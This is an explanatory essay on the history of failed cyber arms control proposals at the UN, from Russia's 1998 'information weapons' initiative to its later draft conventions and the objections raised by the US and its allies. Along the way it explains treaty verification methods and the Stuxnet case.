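# Failed proposals for cyber arms control, and the claim that AI treaties cannot be verified

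## How arms control is checked, and what a cyber weapon is

Cyber arms control is the attempt to limit the means of attacking computer systems through agreements between states. No worldwide treaty does this. In 1998, Russia asked the United Nations to restrict what it called information weapons. The United States and its allies declined, and the two sides have disagreed ever since. Scholars have mostly argued that the effort failed because nobody could check whether a state was keeping such a treaty, and people who doubt that states could agree to limit artificial intelligence have made much the same argument. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how states check treaties and what an inspector would look for in the case of a computer attack.

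Russia took its proposal to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all member states debate disarmament and international security and draft resolutions for the full Assembly to vote on. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations on these matters, so its resolutions are not binding.

### What arms control limits

Arms control is broader than disarmament. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin took it to include "all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for (quoted in Futter, 2020, *What does cyber arms control look like*). By that standard, a telephone hotline and unwritten restraint both count as arms control.

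Arms control treaties restrict which weapons a state may possess, how many it may have, where it may deploy them or whether it may use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 confined each superpower's missile defences to two sites, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states own them. *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) points out that a limit can be higher than what the parties currently have. Both sides can then build up, but each knows the most the other may have.

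Little of this remains between the largest nuclear powers. New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses how that left the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

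### How states check a treaty

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The standard handbook, *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research group VERTIC, lists three purposes: catching violations, discouraging them, and letting honest parties show that they are honest. None of these requires perfect verification. A government considering cheating cannot be sure of going unnoticed, and that doubt helps to deter it. The other parties do need to discover cheating early enough to respond, and how certain they want to be depends on how much harm it could do. For example, watching every chemical plant in the world around the clock would be enormously expensive, and the handbook judges that declarations, data analysis and random inspections are good enough and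 cost far less.

States have three main tools for checking arms control. The superpowers first relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without entering the other side's sites. They used these means to check the interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, *SALT I*, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Under its first article, neither side would start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July of that year. Missile silos are large and don't move, so satellites could count them. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The negotiators agreed that a silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent during modernisation.

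The phrase was a euphemism for spy satellites, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains. The US government did not admit to photographing other countries from space until President Jimmy Carter said so in a 1978 speech. According to Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, the government made the admission because parts of the American public doubted that anyone could monitor Soviet compliance, and it could hardly reassure them without acknowledging the satellites.

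Arms treaties have sometimes been limited to what countries could check from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and relied on national technical means to catch violations. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), which describes the history of such compromises, also explains why later treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers more than warheads. Negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage can't be used for one. Launchers also happened to be much easier to photograph than warheads.

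The second tool is the declaration. A state reports what it has and where, usually with baseline figures and regular updates, and the other parties or an international agency check the report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest such system. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors account for it using measurements, samples, seals and cameras. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

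A declaration can be correct and still leave something out. Iraq's declared nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards, but the country was also running a secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in 1991. The agency's inspectors had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared places. Its governing board responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. South Africa allowed even more access when it gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s. It let inspectors go anywhere at any time, which few governments do, and they could reconstruct the programme's history and satisfy themselves that nothing was missing.

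The third tool is on-site inspection, in which inspectors from the other side or an international body visit the sites themselves. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted it on a large scale in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. Inspectors visited missile bases, verified the destruction of the missiles, and were permanently stationed at missile production plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects a site of making chemical weapons can also request a challenge inspection, which takes place outside the routine schedule.

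Inspection burdens the host more than any other verification tool, mainly because it can expose secrets and less because of the expense. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at one missile will see other things on the way, and inspectors in a chemical factory may learn commercial secrets. Treaties deal with this through managed access, which lets the host cover equipment that the treaty does not concern or answer a question by a less intrusive method. Governments also have a reason to limit the access they demand to a rival's bases, since they must normally open their own to the same degree. The host must also have agreed to the inspection. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a state may refuse to cooperate with a fact-finding mission from the General Assembly, but not with one that the Security Council has authorised.

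Mayhew and colleagues stress that no verification tool is reliable alone. Inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find, and they can use satellite images to decide where to go next. States have also agreed to treaties with almost no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and an attempt to add one failed in 2001.

### What a computer attack consists of

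A computer attack has four elements, none of which corresponds neatly to a missile silo. A flaw is a mistake in software or in how someone has set it up. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend. The payload carries out the attacker's aim, such as copying files, destroying them or switching off a machine. These three achieve nothing without access, which is a way to get the exploit to the target and keep a foothold there.

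The teaching unit *Cyber arms control* describes the usual stages of a cyberattack, following a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the victim, hides malicious code in a harmless-looking file, such as a PDF, and sends it in a forged email. When the victim opens the file, the exploit runs and installs a small program that lets the attacker back in. The attacker then tries to move from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's before pursuing the real objective.

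A software update that repairs the flaw breaks this chain. Attackers therefore prize zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the public does not yet know about and the software's maker has not repaired. The advantage tends to be short-lived, because using such an exploit gives defenders a chance to find it and repair the flaw. For this reason, Reinhold and Reuter call it a one-shot weapon.

Stuxnet is the best-documented case. Security researchers found the program in the summer of 2010, and Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec analyzed it in their *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Stuxnet targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

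The program exploited four flaws in Microsoft Windows that had no fix at the time. ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, from the US government's team for industrial computer security, gives the same number. Two of the flaws helped Stuxnet spread, one through USB sticks and the other through the Windows printing service, and two gave it more control over machines it had already reached. A security magazine had printed details of the printing flaw in April 2009, and a different piece of malware had used the USB flaw as early as November 2008. Microsoft fixed both only in August and September 2010, after Stuxnet had come to light. Stuxnet's makers did not own these flaws the way an army owns its missiles, because other people had already found two of them and Microsoft could remove the flaws with an update.

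Stuxnet's payload targeted the small Siemens industrial computers that run machinery in a plant. It rewrote their instructions and hid the changes, so an operator who checked the code would have seen nothing wrong. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes how it caused physical damage by manipulating pressure and rotor speed in the centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors are fragile. Before doing any of this, the program checked for one particular industrial set-up. By the end of September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran, and very few of those can have been connected to a centrifuge.

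To write such a payload, the attackers had to know the plant. Engineers configure each of these industrial computers differently, so an outsider would need the design documents. The Symantec researchers speculate that an insider or an earlier piece of spyware stole the documents, that the attackers built a copy of the plant's control equipment to practise on, and that five to ten core developers worked for perhaps six months. The attackers also had two stolen digital certificates, which made parts of the program look like legitimate software from two hardware companies.

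The computers that engineers use to program such equipment are seldom connected to the internet, so somebody, possibly a contractor who didn't know it was there, probably carried Stuxnet inside on a removable drive. Each copy of the program recorded the machines it had passed through. The researchers used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. In one case, the program infected its first machine only twelve hours after it was finished.

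It is hard to say which of these things was the weapon. The file was the only part that anyone could copy, and by the autumn of 2010 it was on tens of thousands of machines where it had nothing to sabotage. It could do damage because its makers knew the inside of one plant and had found a way to get the file into it. An inspector who visited them a year or so earlier might have found some engineering drawings, a room of Siemens equipment and a few programmers. Futter contrasts nuclear weapons, which are big and countable and which states often show off to deter others, with cyber capabilities, which are secret and may lose their value once revealed. The argument that nobody could verify a ban on code starts from this difference.

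### Cyber weapons and dual use

In Western usage, a cyber weapon is code built to disrupt, damage or take over computer systems. The Russian term, "information weapon", also covers means of using information to influence another country's people. Even the narrower Western term has no settled boundary. Some scholars would classify an attack by its target, purpose and intended damage, but Reinhold and Reuter object that this test works only after someone has used the code, and a treaty has to define in advance what it forbids. They add that states have so far used these tools mainly to gain hidden access to other people's systems, which looks more like espionage than an armed attack.

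Much of the software involved is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. For example, a bank that wants to know whether criminals could get into its network can hire testers to run a program that probes every machine, lists the ones with known flaws and tries exploits against them. The testers have the bank's permission, but a thief or a foreign intelligence service can run the same program against the bank without it.

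Governments have tried to write rules for this sort of software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. It defines this software by its function, as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections and then extracts data or changes how a program runs. Some of the tools the bank's testers use seem to fit that definition. Each member state applies the definition under its own national rules. Germany, for example, generally approves exports to EU and NATO countries, but asks more questions about the buyer and the intended use when the customer is elsewhere.

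## Information weapons: what Russia asked the United Nations to restrict

On 23 September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, about the danger of "information weapons" and "information wars". Russia's ambassador to the UN, Sergei Lavrov, asked Annan to circulate the letter and a draft resolution to the member states (Lavrov, 1998, *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*).

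Ivanov explained the two terms together, as one country's actions "to damage the information resources and systems of another country" while protecting its own. This is close to the Western idea of a cyberattack and does not obviously cover propaganda. He admitted that the threat was perhaps only potential so far. But societies had come to depend on vulnerable networks, and he thought the destructive effect of an information weapon might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction.

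Under the draft resolution, the General Assembly would have asked governments for their views on several questions, including whether to develop "international legal regimes to prohibit the development, production or use" of particularly dangerous information weapons. The resolution would not itself have banned anything. A later ban might have covered making the weapons as well as using them, so it could have resembled the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the Geneva Protocol. Governments would also have considered an international centre to monitor threats to the world's information and telecommunications systems. The centre might have warned of a virus, but Ivanov did not propose that it check what states were building.

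### What the General Assembly adopted

Russia had revised the draft by 5 November, when the First Committee approved it without a vote. According to the United Nations press release *Fourteen Draft Resolutions Approved, Five by Recorded Vote* (1998), the revised version asked about legal regimes to make global information systems secure and to combat terrorism and crime, and no longer about banning weapons. When the Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 53/70 on 4 December, "legal regimes" had become "principles". The official document, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), is dated 4 January 1999, when it was distributed, which is why some papers date the resolution to that year.

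| Subject | Russia's draft, September 1998 | Resolution 53/70, December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that the technology could do | It could serve purposes that conflict with the non-use of force, non-interference in internal affairs and human rights | It could harm the security of states |
| Weapons of mass destruction | States need to prevent information technologies with comparable military uses; new technologies might also improve existing weapons of mass destruction or create new ones | No mention |
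| Terrorism and crime | Attacks on vulnerable global networks could be disastrous | States need to prevent criminal or terrorist misuse |
| Talks about threats | Bilateral and multilateral, with help from the Secretary-General and UN bodies | Multilateral |
| First question to governments | Problems with the military use of information technology | Information security in general |
| Second question | The meaning of "information weapon", "information war" and other hostile uses | The meaning of basic notions, including unauthorised interference and misuse |
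| Third question | Whether to ban particularly dangerous information weapons, act against terrorism and crime, and set up a monitoring centre | Whether to develop principles for securing global systems and fighting terrorism and crime |

The adopted text does not mention information weapons. The word "military" remains only in an opening line, which Russia had also used, about the civilian and military applications of science. Russia did keep the item on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

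Sergey Boyko, an expert on the staff of Russia's Security Council, has described the bargaining from the Russian side. *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, published by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, draws on his article. According to this account, a number of mainly Western countries, including the United States, objected to the phrase "legal regimes", and a softer word allowed the resolution to pass by consensus. But that phrase, which the institute attributes to Russia's proposal, comes from the revised draft, so the account omits the larger concession, which was to stop asking about a ban.

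In December 1999 the UN General Assembly passed a second resolution under the same title, which kept "principles" and added that the misuse of information technology could harm states "in both civilian and military fields". The wording weakened further in November 2000, when the Assembly replaced the question about principles with one about the content of certain "concepts". Russia had proposed this word in its own draft for that session, which suggested studying international concepts that might make global systems more secure.

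Georgy Mamedov, a deputy foreign minister, defended the gradual approach in a preface to *Information Challenges to National and International Security* (Alexeyeva, Avcharov and colleagues, 2001). The book's authors included academics and officials from the foreign ministry, the General Staff and the intelligence services. Mamedov attributed the consensus behind Russia's resolutions to the proposal's "constructive and non-confrontational character", and expected Russia to add specific provisions to later resolutions step by step. But these resolutions imposed no limits, and a government that let them pass might still have refused to accept any.

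### Technical and psychological means

Russian writers distinguish between "information-technical" means, such as malware, which act on machines, and "information-psychological" means, which act on people's beliefs and can include television broadcasts.

Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute and a critic of the Russian proposals, explained this division to American readers in *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control* (2010). He relied on Timothy L. Thomas, a specialist on Russian and Chinese information warfare. Ford wrote that the technical side roughly matches what Americans call cyberwar. The psychological side covers attempts to influence an adversary's whole population through the internet and the mass media, in peacetime as well as in war. Ford quotes one Russian analyst who would count "any technical, biological, or social means or system" as a possible information weapon.

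Russian theorists also write about "reflexive control", which means feeding opponents information that leads them to make the choice you want. For example, an army might leak a false plan of attack so that the enemy moves its troops to the wrong place. It makes little difference whether the plan leaks through a hacked computer or a newspaper.

Ford admitted that little official information about Russian doctrine was available, but the book by Alexeyeva and colleagues supports much of the description, and many of its authors were officials. They treat psychological warfare as one of the main areas of cyber warfare, alongside electronic warfare and hacking. The channels they list for influencing people's minds include the mass media, computer networks, virtual reality, gossip and devices that generate acoustic or electromagnetic fields. They consider the mass media the most effective channel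 for reaching large numbers of people, especially television, because viewers feel that they are taking part in the events on the screen.

The paper concedes that governments manipulate people too. It treats influence as harmful if it works against the democratic state's role as guarantor of its citizens' rights and freedoms. It is hard to see how a treaty could use this test, because the government complaining about a foreign broadcast would presumably also judge whether its own conduct was democratic.

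Russia's official policy is equally broad. Its Information Security Doctrine, which the president approved in September 2000, lists "political, economic and social stability" among the state's interests in the information sphere. Western governments usually use "cybersecurity" to mean the safety of computers and networks, while Russia's term "information security" also covers protecting the state against the effects of what people read and watch.

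### From draft principles to a draft convention

Russia combined the two senses in draft principles that it sent to the UN in 2000. The Secretary-General published them in that year's UN report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*. Under the draft, states would refrain from developing or using means of damaging another state's information systems, and from psychologically manipulating its population to destabilise society. In a reply to the United Nations (2001), Russia repeated the draft's definition of a threat to information security as something that endangers the basic interests of individuals, society or the state in the information sphere.

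The principles would not have been binding until states turned them into a treaty. Russia proposed a mechanism to monitor compliance but did not specify who would do the monitoring or what they would monitor.

Russia made more progress with its neighbours. In 2009 it signed a binding agreement on information security with China and four Central Asian states, then the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. The agreement defines information weapons as the technologies, tools and methods used in information warfare, which includes psychological manipulation of a population.

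In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct at the UN. States that joined would have pledged not to use information technology for hostile acts and not to proliferate information weapons. They would also have pledged to help curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability. In January 2015 the four states, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, proposed a revised code. It no longer mentioned information weapons, and it added a pledge not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Neither code provided for inspections. In the 2015 version the sponsors suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their national strategies, from which rivals would learn something about a government's plans but very little about its malware.

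Russia also published a draft treaty in 2011, the *Convention on International Information Security*. It would have been open to all states and would have entered into force after twenty ratifications, binding only the states that ratified it. A party could have withdrawn with a year's notice.

The draft defines information warfare as conflict between states in the "information space". The aim may be to damage computer systems or critical structures, to undermine a political, economic or social system, to destabilise a country through mass psychological campaigns, or to force a government's decisions. An information weapon is any technology, means or method intended for use in such a conflict. Whether a tool counts as a weapon therefore depends on its intended use. A television transmitter would qualify if one government meant to destabilise another with it, but malware that a criminal gang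 wrote to rob banks would not.

Under Article 6, parties would refrain from breaching the integrity of another state's information space, interfering in its internal affairs through information technology, and using "insulting or hostile propaganda" to do so. They would avoid doctrines that might provoke information wars and prevent destructive attacks from their own territory. They would also have a right and a duty to act against "untruthful or distorted messages" that could be considered interference or a danger to world peace.

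A single line of the article deals with information weapons. It requires parties to act to limit the spread of the weapons and the technology for making them. There is no ban on possessing or developing them. Article 5 lets each state determine its own military potential in the information space, taking account of other states' security, and forbids it to seek dominance. Article 7 applies humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, to the choice of means in an international conflict, so the drafters evidently expected some information warfare to remain lawful. The prohibition Russia had raised in 1998 went much further.

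The draft does not require parties to declare their capabilities or accept inspections, and it creates no agency to check compliance. Parties would exchange their national security concepts, share information about crises and consult each other when an activity worried them. They would also cooperate to locate the source of attacks that used their territory. The draft lists the difficulty of identifying attackers as a factor that makes the other threats more dangerous. It allows self-defence only if the source of an attack can be "reliably located", but does not specify who would decide whether it had been.

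### The term after 2011

By 2020 Russia had formally withdrawn the term "information weapons" from the UN debate, according to Xymena Kurowska's chapter in *Governing Cyberspace*, edited by Broeders and van den Berg (2020), but the term remained in Russian policy. In its *Basic principles* on international information security, adopted in 2013, Russia listed the use of information technology "as an information weapon" for hostile acts among the main threats, and set the goal of a legal regime for the "non-proliferation of information weapons". Russia repeated this goal in a statement on the website of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2020).

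The 2013 policy also proposes an international mechanism for "continuous monitoring" to prevent the use of information technology for extremism and interference in states' internal affairs. This differs from arms control verification because the mechanism would monitor how people use networks rather than whether governments keep to limits on their arsenals.

Russia presented new versions of its convention in 2021 and 2023. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in submitting the latest version through the *Letter dated 15 May 2023 from the Permanent Representatives* (United Nations, 2023). The Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* acknowledges in its opening lines that information and communications technologies are dual-use by nature.

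The PIR Center's summary of the convention's main provisions covers conduct and does not mention information weapons. States that joined could not use force against another state's information infrastructure, or use information technology to undermine another state's sovereignty, violate its territorial integrity or interfere in its internal affairs. The listed threats include cyberattacks, secret functions in software, manufacturers who conceal flaws in their products, and information that harms a state's political, social, "spiritual, moral, and cultural foundations".

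States would settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, including consultations between the national bodies that deal with cyberattacks. They would also have to refrain from baseless accusations, especially as grounds for sanctions. This rule could protect a government from being wrongly blamed for an attack, but it could also protect a guilty one, since the PIR Center describes no inspectors who could gather evidence on the accused state's territory. The institute adds that UN members have not yet begun a substantive discussion of the draft.

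### Three cases

If a foreign military hid malware in a power grid's control system so that it could switch off the electricity in a future war, both the Russian and the Western definitions would fit the case well. The malware would damage another country's systems, as in Ivanov's letter, and it would be a technology intended for attacking a critical structure, as in the 2011 draft. Western governments would call it a cyber weapon. But the 2011 definition depends on intention, and the victim would find the same foothold in its network whether the intruders wanted to cut the power or only to copy the grid's engineering plans. If they only wanted the plans, their program might not be an information weapon, although the intrusion would probably still break the rule on the integrity of another state's information space.

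A foreign news site is harder to classify. An independent newspaper might publish an investigation into corruption in a neighbouring country's government, which many people there read online. The article damages no computer system, so Ivanov's 1998 definition doesn't obviously cover it. The site is probably not an information weapon under the 2011 draft either, because information warfare there is a conflict between states and the newspaper is acting for itself. A broadcaster that a foreign government pays and directs might well be an information weapon under that draft.

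The neighbouring government could also object on other grounds. The 2011 draft's list of threats to peace includes sending information across borders in breach of international law and "the national legislation of the government involved", and using disinformation to erode traditional moral values. If officials considered the article distorted and a form of interference, they could invoke their duty to act against it. The draft guarantees freedom of speech and forbids states to cut off their citizens' access to information. But it makes an exception for protecting "national and social security", and lets no outside body decide whether a government has abused it.

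A final example is a government that runs thousands of false social media accounts to convince voters in another country that their election was rigged. If the purpose is to destabilise the country, this is very close to the mass psychological campaign in the 2011 definition. It is not a cyber weapon in the Western sense, because no code breaks into anything. The accounts run on the same software as everyone else's, so an inspector would need to find out who controlled them and why. Messages from real citizens who had moved abroad and believed the election was rigged might look much the same.

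### The reasons Russia has given

Ivanov's main argument in 1998 was the danger of an arms race. He said governments had to prevent "a fundamentally new area of international confrontation", which might consume resources that countries needed for peaceful development. Three years later, Alexeyeva and colleagues made a similar case, warning of the uncontrolled spread of cyber weapons and of destruction that might be worse than people then expected.

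According to Kurowska, Russia hoped to copy features of the nuclear non-proliferation regime and wanted to offset Western superiority in the field. Russian diplomats have continued to make the nuclear comparison. Andrey Krutskikh, who contributed to the 2001 book as a foreign ministry official and later headed the ministry's department for international information security, has invoked a new "Cuban missile crisis". The comparison explains why Russia spoke of non-proliferation, but it fits the drafts of the 2010s poorly. Non-nuclear states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, whereas Russia's 2011 draft lets every party decide on its own arsenal.

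Sovereignty and non-interference appear more clearly in the texts. Ivanov mentioned non-interference in 1998, and the PIR Center says that non-interference and the sovereign equality of states are the two principles found throughout the latest convention concept. Under that concept, each government could regulate its "information and cultural space" according to its own laws.

Ford traced this to a belief Russian strategists had held since the Bolshevik Revolution, that ideas could endanger the state. In the 1990s Russian writers came to see their society as highly vulnerable to outside influence and called for defences against "information expansionism". Ford suspected that theories blaming Western psychological operations for the Soviet collapse had contributed to this sense of vulnerability. The list of threats in the 2011 draft similarly ends with "information expansion", meaning control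 over another state's information resources.

Russia also presents its proposals as a defence of weaker countries. Krutskikh has said that developing states become hostages to "cyber neocolonialism". The drafts of 2011 and 2023 list denying countries access to new technology, or making them dependent on it, as a threat. Kurowska thinks Western diplomats would be unwise to dismiss such complaints, even though Russia uses them for its own ends, because many governments outside the West share them.

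Russia's armed forces use the term "information weapons" too. In a document on their activities in the information space, the Russian Government defines military conflict there as a way of settling "international or domestic differences using information weapons", and describes the forces' task as containing, preventing and resolving such conflicts. A state that had these weapons could still sincerely want to limit them, as the nuclear powers did when they negotiated over their missiles. But if Russia had promised to refrain from psychological campaigns, it would have been promising to give up methods that its strategists valued highly, and the drafts gave other countries no way to check whether Russia kept its promise.

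Russian scholars also make a legal argument for a treaty. Anatoly Streltsov, another contributor to the 2001 book, and two colleagues argued in 2016 that existing international procedural law is not adapted to information technology. They said that states lack a common understanding of some of what the law would have to regulate, such as the use of this technology as a means of warfare, so custom and general principles offer little help. Russian diplomats conclude that states need new, binding rules. Western governments have replied that international law already applies.

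## Why the United States and its allies refused a treaty

Russia first tried to reach an understanding with the United States alone. In 1998 its diplomats wanted the two presidents to issue a statement on information security, but the joint declaration of 2 September covered the subject much more briefly than they had hoped. According to Tikk-Ringas's short history of the First Committee's work on the subject, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication* (2012), Russia then turned to the UN. Ivanov's letter to Kofi Annan followed three weeks after the declaration.

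The US armed forces published a doctrine for information operations that same year. Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience* explains that Russia was wary of American thinking on information warfare when it went to the First Committee. Russia was asking for limits from the country many considered the leader in the field. Maurer's *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations* (2011) cites three experts at Russia's defence ministry who later argued that this lead gave Washington a reason to refuse. American officials gave other reasons, which changed over the years.

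### The replies of 1999

The General Assembly's first resolution had invited governments to send their views, and ten had done so by the time of the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* of 10 August 1999. They were Australia, Belarus, Brunei, Cuba, Oman, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Johnson's *Is It Time for a Treaty on Information Warfare?*, a chapter in a US Naval War College volume, only Belarus and Cuba supported Russia's call for negotiations.

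The United States considered it "premature to try to formulate overarching principles" for information security as a whole, but it did not call a treaty impossible. It wanted a good deal of systematic thinking first, with the UN concentrating on criminals and terrorists in the meantime. The British government also wanted the UN to put computer crime first.

The Americans had doubts about the forum as well. They pointed out that information security also involved trade, intellectual property and law enforcement, which the First Committee does not handle. Australia and the United Kingdom likewise wanted the committee to have only a limited role. A government could have made all these arguments for waiting or going elsewhere while still expecting to negotiate a treaty later. Diplomats may also have said "premature" as a polite way to refuse.

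### The Geneva meeting

Two weeks after the report, on 25 and 26 August, the UN's disarmament department and UNIDIR held a private meeting in Geneva in response to the UN General Assembly's resolution. More than 60 people from over 40 countries attended. The published summary concludes that existing approaches to arms control were "unlikely to be effective" in limiting the capabilities states developed or in preventing others from getting them. It gives no argument for this and does not mention verification.

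Many participants, though not all, thought the existing laws of armed conflict could cover information operations "with adaptation", but they didn't settle what the adaptation would involve.

According to the summary, a few major powers had built up their capabilities for information operations. They objected to limits on this build-up and thought it impractical to stop other countries from following. They also wanted to remain free to use these capabilities without becoming vulnerable themselves. States that felt vulnerable wanted multilateral limits on the major powers. Russia promoted its proposals at the meeting, but Johnson reports little support for anything beyond further study.

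### What the Pentagon's lawyers thought

In the same year, lawyers in the US Defense Department's Office of General Counsel assessed how international law applied to information operations. They found nothing that would prevent the operations the department then had in mind, although they saw many areas of uncertainty. In most of these areas, they saw no particularly good reason for the United States to support new treaties, with the main exception being cooperation against crime.

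The lawyers wrote that interfering with an enemy's computers could spare civilians and American troops, cost relatively little and require fewer bases abroad. But the United States depended on information systems more than any other country, so it was also the most exposed to attack. The lawyers could not say whether an effective ban on certain operations might better serve the country's long-term interests, because policymakers had not yet decided what those interests were.

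They compared the question with proposals to ban weapons in space. Very few countries could expect to have space weapons soon, so the others had an obvious reason to support a ban. But anyone with a desktop computer and an internet connection could get hacking tools and find targets, so every state could expect to be both attacker and victim. The idea of weak countries trying to restrain a strong one therefore fits cyber arms control less well than it fits space weapons, and Johnson makes the same point.

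When discussing a possible treaty, the lawyers mentioned the difficulty of agreeing on definitions, the huge number of systems and potential attackers, and the speed of technical change, but not verification. They discussed the difficulty of detecting an operation and identifying who was behind it in a separate passage on whether a foreign court could convict an American operator, which they thought unlikely.

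### The American reply of 2004

The United States gave a much firmer answer on 13 July 2004, shortly before a UN expert group was due to study the subject. It now considered an international convention on military uses of information technology "completely unnecessary" because the law of armed conflict already governed such uses, through its principles of necessity, proportionality and the limitation of collateral damage. The full text is in the United Nations' *Los avances en la información y las telecomunicaciones* (2004), the Spanish edition of a report by the Secretary-General.

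Under these principles, an army that wanted to cut the power to an enemy headquarters would have to consider the effect on a hospital on the same grid, whether it used a bomb or malware. But the principles govern how armies fight, not how many exploits a government may collect in peacetime. Russia had asked in 1998 about banning development and production as well as use, and the American argument covered only use.

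The second objection was that a treaty could license censorship. The United States wrote that the proposals would implicitly let governments approve or ban information from abroad that they considered politically, socially or culturally destabilising. It cited Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information regardless of frontiers. Poland in 2000 and the United Kingdom in 2004 opposed extending "security" to cover information itself.

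Cuba's reply from the same year, published by the United Nations, helps to explain the concern. Cuba complained that the United States broadcast about 2,200 hours of hostile radio and television a week, which it called illegal under international law. It also wanted an intergovernmental system to administer and control the internet. A government that expected Cuba to help interpret a treaty on information security had reason to be careful about the wording. Even so, this was an objection to rules about content. A treaty that covered only damage to computer systems might have avoided it, but the United States did not propose one.

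The Americans wanted better defences instead. They argued that the main threat came from organised criminals, hackers and terrorists, and that attacks used similar tools and did similar damage regardless of the attacker or motive. They concluded that each country should protect its own critical networks, set up warning systems, hold exercises, and train people to investigate attacks. This has a practical advantage over arms control, because repairing a flaw keeps out foreign armies as well as thieves, without anyone having to trust a rival's promise. But a state can improve its defences and sign a treaty too, so this argument doesn't show that limits would be useless.

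The United States was open to some binding agreements about computers. It and 34 other states had signed the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which covers national criminal laws and cooperation between police forces. Johnson thought crime was a good subject for agreement partly because it did not directly involve national security.

### Third parties

A treaty between governments would not bind a gang of hackers. In its 1999 reply, the United States noted that government programmes were "by no means the only appropriate focus", because individuals and companies mattered too. The participants in Geneva worried that it was hard to tell vandals from state aggressors.

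Johnson adds that investigators who find an intruder may still be unable to tell whether a state sponsored the intrusion. He cites a 1987 case in which West German authorities traced more than 200 intrusions into US government computers to four German citizens, who turned out to be working for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. A government that had signed a treaty could leave attacks to people like these and deny any involvement.

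Investigators had identified the KGB's hackers because another government helped. Johnson contrasts this with several thousand intrusions into American military systems in early 1999, which apparently came from Russian territory. Russia "essentially stonewalled" requests for help investigating them. This must have made Russia's proposals harder to accept, since its 1998 draft had called for international cooperation on threats of this kind.

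### When verification became an objection

The dates below come from Tikk-Ringas's survey of the views that governments sent to the UN up to 2011. The exception is the British statement of 1999, which Johnson describes.

| Objection | United States | Other Western governments |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime is more urgent | 1999, 2004 | United Kingdom 1999, 2004 |
| Other forums already deal with much of the subject | 1999 | Australia 1999; Sweden, for EU states, 2001; United Kingdom 2004 |
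| Security should not extend to information itself | 2004 | Poland 2000; United Kingdom 2004 |
| The law of armed conflict already covers military uses | 2004 | United Kingdom 2004 |
| Nobody could verify a treaty | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The American reply of 2004 does not mention verification anywhere, although it was written to explain why a convention was the wrong approach.

Johnson had already raised the objection about verification in a chapter he wrote after a Naval War College conference in June 1999. He listed the "apparent impossibility of verification" among the obstacles to an arms control agreement, along with the difficulty of defining the forbidden capabilities, the fact that governments had no monopoly on them, and the speed at which they changed. He was giving his personal opinion, and he mentioned verification only in that phrase. His conclusions put more weight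 on how poorly governments understood the subject and their own long-term interests in it.

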